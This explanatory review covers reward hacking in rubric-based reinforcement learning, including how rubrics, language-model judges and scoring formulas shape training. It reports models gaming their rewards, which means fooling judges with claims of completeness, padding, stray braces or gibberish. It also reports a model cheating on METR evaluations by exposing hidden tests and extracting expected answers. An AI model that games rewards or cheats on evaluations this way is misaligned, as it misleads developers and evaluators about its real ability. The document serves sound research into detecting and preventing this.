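# Reward Hacking in Open-Ended and Expert Tasks, and the Auditing of Rubrics Used as Rewards

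## How written criteria became training rewards

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no answer key, such as giving medical advice or analysing a legal problem. Each task comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A second language model scores the trained model's answers against the rubric, and that score serves as the reward. Reinforcement learning had already succeeded in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and in 2025 researchers took up the rubric-based method to extend this success to expert work. However, a model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers, a failure researchers call reward hacking. Auditing a rubric means testing it for ways a model could do this, usually before training begins.

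A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution determined by its parameters. Pretraining on large amounts of text first sets those parameters, and reinforcement learning then adjusts them. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes an answer to a task, and a scoring procedure gives the answer a number, called the reward. An update to the parameters then makes the tokens of high-reward answers more probable and those of low-reward answers less probable. This process doesn't require showing the policy a correct answer. Over many rounds, the policy moves towards whatever kind of answer gets high rewards, so the scoring procedure largely determines what the model learns.

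### Rewards that a program can compute

A reward is verifiable when a mechanical check produces it. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, explain the appeal of such rewards with Sudoku, where anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid, but experts take a long time to fill in the hardest ones. Competition mathematics problems have unique final answers, code can be run against unit tests, and a short Python script can confirm that a text uses a given word five times. In science, mechanical checks work only for questions with one correct answer, such as multiple-choice questions.

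Most professional work can't be checked this way, even when the answer seems to be a single number. One training task in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula multiplies his base deficit by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer is about 150, because doctors correct only part of the deficit at first to avoid overshooting. A program that searched for 780 would reward the wrong plan, while searching for 150 would let through an answer with no reasoning and no warning.

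Tasks in law, finance and report writing are further from having a checkable answer. Wang and colleagues' tasks require multi-page reports of the kind a professional might ask a junior colleague to draft. One task is to explain how a vaccine-funding body raised money on capital markets, assess whether it succeeded, and identify three to five other causes that could use the same approach. Many different memos would be good answers. An answer can also be strong in one respect and weak in another, because its quality depends on correctness, completeness, relevance and safety, among other things.

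Before rubrics, developers had two main substitutes for an answer key. They could train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, but this requires many comparisons and, as Gunjal and colleagues note, the model tends to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. They could also ask a language model to score each answer from 1 to 10. Both methods combine everything that matters into one number, so developers can't see how each quality was judged.

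### Rubrics, criteria and judges

A rubric divides a score into separate criteria. An answer either meets each criterion or does not, and each criterion is weighted by its importance. Wang and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant for a Tuesday dinner in New York with a vegan friend. Many restaurants would do, but each has to meet the criteria of being open that night, serving vegan food and being in the city.

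The rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven criteria. Applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 milliequivalents are worth 5 points each. Explaining why the first correction should be partial is worth 4, showing the steps of the calculation and using the patient's data accurately are worth 3 each, and interpreting the base deficit is worth 2. The last is a negative criterion, which describes a fault and subtracts points if the answer has it. It has a weight of −1 and applies if the answer leaves out the risks of overcorrection.

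*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of finance and law questions, required each criterion to test exactly one thing, to have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and to contain all the information needed to apply it. No two criteria could penalize the same mistake, and together they had to cover everything in a perfect response. The experts first assigned each criterion one of six severity levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole-number weight between −10 and 10. One negative criterion penalizes an answer for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

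The judge is the language model that applies the rubric. It usually receives an answer and one criterion, and returns yes or no. Wang and colleagues withhold even the original task from their judge, since each criterion should stand on its own. Training needs a model as the judge because of the volume of grading. Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria, and their policy writes 16 answers to each task. Grading every criterion separately therefore takes an average of 120 verdicts per task, or about 2.4 million for one pass through about 20,000 tasks.

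Benchmark builders usually decide whether to trust a judge's verdicts by comparing them with experts' verdicts. For *PRBench*, Akyürek and colleagues had candidate judges and two experts grade answers to 101 tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.605, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.589. The team then chose o4-mini, which scored 0.603 and cost less. In *ProfBench*, the human annotators reached 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters, so a judge would need much higher agreement to be as reliable as a second expert there than in *PRBench*.

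### From verdicts to a score

Two formulas for turning the verdicts into one number are common. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets to the weights, taken without their minus signs, of the negative criteria that it avoids, and divide by the sum of all weights without signs:

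**normalized score = (positive weight met + negative weight avoided) / (all weight, signs ignored)**

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, who train models on tasks and rubrics that another model writes, use the rule of the benchmarks they test on. It subtracts the cost of faults from the points earned and divides by the points available:

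**net score = (positive weight met − negative weight incurred) / (all positive weight)**

Take a rubric with weights 5, 3, 2 and −5. The positive weights sum to 10 and the weights without signs to 15.

| Answer | Normalized score | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the criteria worth 5 and 3, avoids the fault | 13/15 = 0.87 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Meets the same two, commits the fault | 8/15 = 0.53 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
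| Meets only the criterion worth 5, avoids the fault | 10/15 = 0.67 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Meets nothing, avoids the fault | 5/15 = 0.33 | 0/10 = 0 |

Within one task, the two formulas always rank answers in the same order, because the normalized score equals (P × net score + N) / (P + N), where P is the total positive weight and N is the total negative weight without its sign. An answer with no relevant content has a net score of zero but gets a third of the maximum normalized score for avoiding the fault. Committing the fault deducts a third of the maximum normalized score and half of the maximum net score. The net score can also be negative, as with an answer that meets only the criterion worth 3 and commits the fault, which scores −0.2. Clipping the net score at zero, as Dai and colleagues do for one of the measures they report, gives that answer the same score as an empty one.

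Gunjal and colleagues get a normalized score by wording each pitfall as something to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns those points only if it avoids the pitfall. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, rather than calculating a score from the individual criteria. This implicit method did best overall in their experiments, but it hides how much each criterion counted.

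### How a score changes the model

A score is of little use in training until it is compared with other scores. Most rubric work makes this comparison with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. An earlier standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of a group of answers that the policy writes to the same task.

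Suppose the four answers in the table form a group and the net score is the reward. The mean reward is 0.4, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean. The advantages are +0.4 for the good answer, −0.1 for the same answer with the fault, +0.1 for the one that meets only the main criterion, and −0.4 for the empty one. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a crucial sentence and the padding next to it get equal credit. To limit the change, the algorithm clips how far one update can push a token's probability and penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference copy of itself.

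*DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, while Dai and colleagues only subtract the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the normalized and net scores produce identical updates, because rescaling or shifting all the scores in a group then has no effect. If the mean is only subtracted, the normalized score produces updates in the same direction but smaller, two thirds the size in the four-weight example.

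Training reinforces any answer that scores above its group's mean, even if the answer is not good. The faulty answer above scored 0.3, which was below its group's mean, but in a group whose other members scored 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the mean would be 0.2 and the same answer, fault included, would have an advantage of +0.1. If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics, therefore discards groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong. Rubric scores have many intermediate values and so produce fewer such ties, which is part of their appeal as rewards.

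### From benchmark to reward

Language models were trained on written criteria before rubrics were written for individual tasks. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, a language model compared pairs of answers against a short list of principles in plain English, and its choices replaced human labels about harmful content. The same general principles applied to every request.

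Rubrics for individual tasks became prominent through their use in evaluating models. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares a Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades the responses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, instruction-following and understanding of context. Later benchmarks extended the format to other professions and harder requests.

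| Benchmark | Tasks | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 health conversations | 48,562 criteria by 262 physicians |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 clinicians' requests: consultation, research, writing | One physician-written rubric per task |
| PRBench | 600 finance and 500 law questions; the Hard subset has 300 and 250 | 19,356 criteria by 182 professionals, 10 to 30 per task |
| ProfBench | 80 report tasks, 20 each in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting | About 15 to 60 criteria per task, by 38 annotators |

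Long answers tend to meet more criteria, so HealthBench Professional adjusts the net score for length, which matters for training. It subtracts 0.0147 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 6 points out of 100. A full score does not represent the level of a competent doctor. Physicians' own answers scored 43.7 on this benchmark, and GPT-5.4 in a workspace built for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

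Gunjal and colleagues adapted rubric-based testing to train models. They point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion of weight 1, which a program checks by comparing the answer with the known solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science tasks, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best method beat training on a judge's 1-to-10 score given without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26 points would count as 30%.

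A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 for testing, examined where the gains came from. Training on the judge's bare mark produced a policy that scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer but no rubric raised the score to 31.7%. A model-written rubric raised it to 32.0% when written without a reference answer and to 35.9% when based on one. Spelling out the criteria therefore helped about as much as supplying an expert's answer, and combining them helped more than either alone. In the main comparison, using the same generic criteria for every task worked less well than using task-specific rubrics.

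GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the trained policies on HealthBench, so the HealthBench gains may reflect that model's grading preferences rather than better medical answers. The GPQA-Diamond gain is not affected by this problem because that test has an answer key, but it is much smaller.

### Why models came to write the rubrics

Experts take too long to write rubrics for training at this scale. Each ProfBench task took an annotator 10 to 20 hours, and reviewers still marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. At that pace, writing the tasks and rubrics for a training set of 20,000 would take 200,000 to 400,000 hours of professional time. Gunjal and colleagues instead used GPT-4o and o3-mini to write their rubrics, with reference answers from existing datasets in place of expert guidance.

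How much quality is lost when models write rubrics in place of experts depends on what the models have to work from. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, policies trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, slightly below the 35.9% for model-written rubrics based on reference answers. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones on RubricBench raised the judge's accuracy by about 27%. The first result measures a trained policy's skill and the second a judge's accuracy, and Gunjal and colleagues' best rubrics were based on expert-style answers. Their models were also poor at foreseeing errors. Removing all the negative criteria from the rubrics left the trained policy's score unchanged at 37.2%, and they suggest that anticipating a model's likely failures takes human intuition and domain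 knowledge.

*GAPS* (2025), another clinical benchmark, argues that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted their criteria without stating a rationale or linking them to medical evidence. It instead generates criteria from clinical guidelines. Other systems select criteria from an existing set or retrieve similar examples to imitate. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that nearly all of these systems still produce a weighted sum of plain-language items, and that a person or language model has to judge whether each item is met.

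Dai and colleagues remove the remaining human reference point. Their system gives a model only a general description of the target work. The model then invents a clinician's request, retrieves medical passages, and writes the task and its rubric together. No reference answer exists at any stage, so the basic procedure has no step that would reveal a poor rubric.

### What counts as reward hacking

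A rubric score is a proxy reward for the quality people want, no matter how well the rubric is written. Reward hacking happens when training raises the score while the intended quality stalls or falls. If both stay low, the policy has failed to learn, which is not reward hacking.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if two policies π and π′ exist such that

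**J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).**

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but makes the true outcome worse. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have those two rooms cleaned. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no change can raise the reward while leaving the owner worse off, even though the kitchen is missing. Omissions are harmless as long as everything left out is together worth no more than the least valuable item the reward includes.

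The four-weight rubric easily fails this test. If its −5 criterion penalizes a dangerous dose, an answer that recommends the dose but meets the criteria worth 5 and 3 scores 3/10, while a thin but safe answer that meets only the criterion worth 2 scores 2/10. Any doctor would prefer the safe answer, so a policy that switched to the dangerous one to raise its score would have got worse. A weight of −7 would lower the dangerous answer's score to 1/10 and correct the order in this case.

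Adjusting weights cannot fully remove the problem. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, as language models do, every proxy is hackable unless the proxy or the true reward is constant, or both rank all policies identically. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative. A proxy counts as hackable if any change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, however unlikely training is to make that change, so nearly every usable reward is hackable by this definition.

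*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a policy for a proxy and getting less true reward than a base policy earns. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. This definition excludes a policy that improves, then starts exploiting its reward and loses only part of the improvement, as one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policies did. The broader definition, which requires only that quality stall or fall while the score rises, includes it.

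## Why open-ended tasks give rewards that are easier to exploit

Nearly every usable reward is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, so verifiable rewards and rubric scores differ in how easily a policy finds an exploit. Four claims support the view that rubric scores are easier to exploit. A rubric states only part of what people want from an answer. A model has to read the answer to apply the rubric, and it can misread it. Training samples many answers and reinforces those that score well, even if they don't deserve to. In expert work, the judge and the rubric's writer may both fail to recognise a wrong answer. Only the claim about expert work has not been tested directly, but parts of the argument also apply to checkable tasks.

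### A rubric states only part of what is wanted

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, describe the problem formally. Each task s has a set C(s) of everything a good answer must satisfy. R(s, a, c) is 1 if answer a satisfies requirement c and 0 if it doesn't, and the answer is correct only if the product of all these values is 1:

**correct(s, a) = ∏ R(s, a, c), over every c in C(s)**

For a biography, the set of requirements C(s) has one requirement for each factual claim, so a patient checker could list them all, but for a program it covers correct behaviour on every possible input, which nobody can list. Even with a full list, a designer would have to decide how much each requirement should count. A rubric of 7 or 30 criteria is a small selection from C(s), and a policy gets no reward for satisfying the rest. Most of the omitted requirements concern faults, which are harder to list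 than merits.

Test suites also check only some of the behavior that correct code should have. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, which found that the tests for 28.5% of the tasks accept an incorrect patch. Mathematics problems with a single final answer come closest to being completely specified, provided that how the policy reached the answer doesn't matter.

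Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment shows that an incomplete check can cause hacking even when a program applies it without error. To explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request, their policy names the features of the request that decided the outcome. Each request is described by ten features with only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The exact reward gives credit for naming those features and leaving out the others. One of the incomplete versions checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision, so the policy loses no reward for naming extra ones.

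After 150 training steps on the incomplete version, the policy's reward was 0.940, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs. The policy had learned to pad its explanations, and late in training it named eight features when only three decided the outcome. All ten replication runs showed some damage, though the amount varied between replications. Many rubrics encourage the same padding through presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, regardless of what else it says.

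An even less complete check, which covered only whether the policy had named the right decision, caused no hacking. Every answer soon scored full marks, so in 137 of the 150 steps there were no differences in score for the policy to learn from. An omission becomes an exploit when the policy can use it to get more reward.

Rubrics written by models seem especially easy to exploit. Dai and colleagues classed nearly 99% of their model-written task-rubric pairs as hackable. Their test was strict, since a rubric passed only if an honest answer scored at least 0.20 higher than a deliberately useless one.

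### A model has to read the answer

Claims in an answer can sway the judge that grades it, whereas a program's comments don't affect whether it passes its tests. In early training runs for *AdvancedIF* (2025), which used rubrics to teach models to follow instructions, the policy added lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers to get undeserved credit. Fine-tuning the judge helped, and adding two criteria that told it to look for such tricks ended the problem in those experiments.

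A fair comparison of judges with mechanical checks would require training the same policy on the same tasks with each. This is impossible for open-ended tasks because they have no mechanical check. The nearest substitute is mathematics, where either a mechanical check or a model can compare the policy's final answer with the reference answer.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. More than 99% of the answers their rule-based checkers accepted were correct. However, the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, because rules often fail to match equivalent forms such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The researchers therefore had a small model re-examine the rejected answers.

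| Check used in training | Best average on six mathematics benchmarks | Did the policy hack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | No |
| Rules, then an untrained 1.5B judge | 57.3 | No |
| Rules, then the same judge fine-tuned for checking | 55.6 | Yes, after about 450 iterations |

Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers, raising precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62. During the policy's training, however, the policy learned to produce answers that this judge wrongly accepted, such as a lone opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish. The training reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's independent scores for the same answers fell sharply. Another fine-tuned judge, which gives verdicts without written reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's scores throughout. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was therefore a poor predictor of whether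 the policy would hack it.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also replaced the rule with a judge, this time on school-level mathematics problems, and found similar results. The judge was a 1.5B model that was given the correct answer. Its scores rose sharply while accuracy on the test set peaked early, and the policy filled its answers with unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point prevented the worst of this.

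Other results favour language-model judges. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), grading with a strong model instead of rules made little difference when the answers were mostly numbers, but training worked much better with the model when the answers were complex expressions. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained a policy using a language-model judge as the reward. The judge did no harm because its errors left the ranking of explanations largely intact.

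Rule-based checks mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which wastes good attempts but doesn't reward a policy for bad ones. Judges more often accept wrong answers, and a policy can learn to produce more of those. These experiments may understate the problem in open-ended work, because the mathematics judges had a reference answer to compare against, while a rubric judge usually has only the criterion and its own reading of the text.

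### Training repeats whatever scores

Suppose a judge wrongly credits 5% of the criteria that answers fail to meet, a slightly lower error rate than that of the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests. If none of 16 sampled answers meets a given criterion and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer gets undeserved credit is 56% (1 − 0.95^16). If each answer misses three criteria, the judge gives 48 such verdicts and the chance rises to 91%. Other things being equal, training then reinforces the wrongly credited answer.

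Independent errors do less damage than this suggests. If the judge always recognizes when an answer meets a criterion, answers that meet it earn 1 and answers that miss it earn 0.05 on average. The average gap shrinks from 1 to 0.95, but the better answer still earns more on average. The answers credited by mistake have nothing in common, so repeated updates don't push the policy in any one direction, though training becomes noisier and slightly slower.

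If the judge's errors are perfectly correlated, so that it wrongly credits either all 16 answers or none, the chance of any undeserved credit falls to 5%. When it does happen, every answer gets the same bonus, which the algorithm removes by subtracting the group's mean. Errors are harmful when they follow a feature that only some answers have, such as a sentence claiming that the answer is complete, because that feature then gets an advantage every time it appears.

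*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies errors of this kind by calculating each pattern's exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. Exposure is the share of the policy's answers that show the pattern, multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it and by the 256 answers in each step. A pattern that appears in 2% of answers and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.

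Researchers trained a 1.5B model on mathematics against seven judges. They used fine-tuning to plant exploitable patterns, such as a lone brace or the words "Thought process:", because these were very rare in the model's natural output (19 of 174,760 answers). The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. A policy can therefore complete a run without finding a serious weakness in its judge. Because the patterns were planted, the experiment can't show how often policies find such weaknesses on their own.

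All 12 cases came from hard problems, which the untrained model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an accepted answer in a group of eight has an advantage of √(7(1 − q) / 8q), where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. That advantage is about 2.5 if the judge accepts only one answer and about 0.5 if it accepts six. A wrongly accepted answer therefore gets a much larger advantage on problems that the policy rarely solves correctly.

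Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in the judge during rubric-based training. They added 0.5 to an answer's reward if it had a chosen feature: certain words, a set format, blessing phrases or praise of itself. Hacking followed in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, it began at step 116 for the favoured words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. Early in training, good answers had contained the favoured words slightly more often than poor ones, and self-praise clearly less often. Rewarding good answers therefore helped to spread the favoured words. The medical policy trained with the self-praise bonus ended at 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus.

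### Earlier experience with learned reward models

Researchers had studied this problem before rubrics came into use, in reward models trained on people's choices between answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far they could optimize a policy against such a reward before quality fell. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which first rose and then fell.

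They described the distance a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. They fitted one formula for reinforcement learning and one for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest:

**gold score, best-of-n = d(α − βd)**

**gold score, reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)**

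Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly the proxy's errors overtake them. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not exploit the proxy noticeably more. Penalizing distance from the starting policy worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

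Gao and colleagues also calculated that if a proxy were true quality plus independent noise, with equal variance in each, half of any apparent gain would be real and quality would keep rising with the proxy score. The observed fall in quality therefore suggests errors that optimization can exploit, as in the judge experiments.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, σ the spread in quality between answers, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true quality is at most

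**σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})**

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this ceiling, and more data raises it very slowly. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, increasing the comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million would raise it by only 8%. Experiments with a 70B gold model closely matched the predicted shape. The result is for rewards learned from comparisons, so it doesn't provide a figure for rubrics.

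People can read a rubric, so a developer who notices that no criterion covers dangerous doses can add one, whereas correcting a learned reward model means collecting more comparisons and retraining it. A separate verdict on each criterion also makes mistakes easier to locate. Mahmoud and colleagues traced 53,447 undeserved credits to particular criteria and sorted them by kind of error, which a single learned score would not have allowed. However, the judge may accept something other than what the written criteria require. For example, nobody could have predicted from *AdvancedIF*'s criteria that its judge would credit an answer for praising itself.

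### When nobody recognises the wrong answer

Reading a rubric also helps only if the reader knows what a good answer looks like. In the bicarbonate example, a writer who didn't know that the first correction should be partial might have required the full dose from the formula. Even a perfectly accurate judge would then reward the wrong dose, and a reviewer who didn't know this either would approve the rubric.

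Measuring how often this happens is hard because it requires a referee with more expertise than both the judge and the writer. Mahmoud and colleagues count a credit as wrong only when three frontier models all reject it, so they don't count errors that any of the three also makes. They describe their panel as a stronger reference rather than ground truth.

Wu and colleagues compared two rewards for training models to write biographies, which gives some idea of how much outside knowledge helps. One reward came from checking every claim against Wikipedia, and the other came from a learned reward model that gave the whole text one score. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, training raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 86.7% with the fact checks and to 72.3% with the reward model. For four-sentence biographies, training with the reward model lowered the share from 69.6% to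 65.4%. The fact checks both judged claims separately and used an encyclopedia, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. This limits what it can tell us about rubrics, which also provide separate checks but usually don't include an outside source like an encyclopedia.

### Training dynamics as well as specification

These arguments attribute reward hacking to the reward, but the same flawed reward can lead to hacking in one training run and not in another. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) therefore argues that reward hacking is also a problem of training dynamics. The company put a known flaw into the reward and varied the conditions around it. It trained a 1B Llama model to write short texts, and part of the reward depended on whether they contained a secret word that the prompt never mentioned.

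In one set of runs, the task was a story about an ancient forest and only the secret word changed.

| Secret word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rarity delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. In other runs, part of the reward came from using the word "silver" and the rest from mechanical checks, such as writing exactly five sentences and using no commas. When the policy had to pass every check at once, which it almost never managed, half the answers contained "silver" by step 38. Reaching that level took 47 or 51 steps when the checks were so easy that the policy passed from the start, and 58 or 77 steps when it could improve its score on the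 checks gradually. Prime Intellect attributes the longer delay to the reward the policy can still improve on, which competes with the exploit for influence over each update.

Some attempted defences made the hacking worse. Banning the letter "v", and with it the word "silver", encouraged the exploit by making the visible task harder. When the model was told not to write about metals, hacking started at step 41 instead of step 64, and in a 3B model at step 53 instead of step 66. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals may have made related words more likely.

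These rewards were all flawed by design, so the experiments show what governs the speed of hacking once there is something to exploit. They don't show that better specification is unimportant. Prime Intellect's results also differ from those of Lyu and colleagues, who saw no hacking on easy problems. The likely reason is that Lyu and colleagues' judges gave only a pass or a fail, so an exploit couldn't score higher than a correct answer, while Prime Intellect's secret word added to the score even when the policy had done everything else right. A rubric score is also a sum, so undeserved credit on one criterion can still raise one answer above another after the policy has learned to meet the other criteria.

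### Checkable tasks are hacked too

Prime Intellect's rewards were entirely mechanical, and much more capable models also exploit mechanical checks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

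METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. These evaluations tested a finished model, so they can't show which training rewards led to the behaviour, but they do show that mechanical checks don't always prevent exploits.

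The remaining difference is in how people can confirm an exploit. If a model extracted the expected answer, the commands it ran are on record, and an investigator can block access to the answer or run the program on new tests. Someone still has to notice the cheating and decide what the task allowed, but much of the evidence is mechanical.

Such a rerun can't show whether a high-scoring medical memo is padded, misleading or worse than a shorter one. That takes another judgement, which may be wrong in the same way as the first. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and human annotators agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 on mathematics answers with a reference, far above the agreement between PRBench's experts. ProfBench's annotators agreed much more closely than PRBench's experts, but even full agreement that an answer meets its criteria doesn't show that the answer is good.

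## When the judge credits criteria the answer did not meet

Judge error occurs when the judge credits a criterion that the answer, read strictly, does not meet. Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate question recommends 150 milliequivalents but never explains why the first correction should be partial. If the judge awards the 4 points for that explanation anyway, the criterion is sound but the judge has misapplied it. A rubric fault occurs when a worse answer scores higher even though the judge applies the rubric correctly. If the rubric had required the full 780 milliequivalents, even a perfect judge would have rewarded a dangerous plan. A better judge can reduce judge error, but correcting a rubric fault requires rewriting the rubric.

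Some cases can look like either judge error or a rubric fault. Suppose a criterion says "Lists warning signs that need urgent care, including chest pain, breathlessness and fainting", and a judge credits an answer that mentions only fainting. The judge is right under the grading instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues give their judges. An answer normally has to satisfy every part of a criterion, but if the criterion introduces a list with "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer doesn't need every item. If the rubric's writer wanted all three signs, the rubric's wording is at fault. If the criterion had said "lists all three of the following signs", the same credit would be judge error.

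Mahmoud and colleagues measure judge error by giving the same answers, rubrics and instructions to the judge that supplies the training reward and to a panel of models that checks it. Any difference in the scores then comes from how the models apply the criteria. This comparison doesn't reveal faults in the rubrics, so the researchers look for those separately with judges given no rubric.

### A weak judge and a strong one

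The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four runs, two on medical tasks and two on science tasks. The two runs in each domain differed only in the judge, which was weak in one and strong in the other. The training sets had 12,519 medical tasks and 19,806 science tasks, with automatically generated rubrics from a collection called RubricHub. The policy wrote 16 answers to each task and went through the tasks five times.

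To choose the judges, the researchers had several candidate models grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 tasks in each domain. They compared the verdicts with the majority vote of the reference panel, which consists of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They chose GPT-4o-mini, which had supplied the rewards in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, as the strong one.

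| Candidate judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Credits, panel rejects | Rejects, panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medical | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

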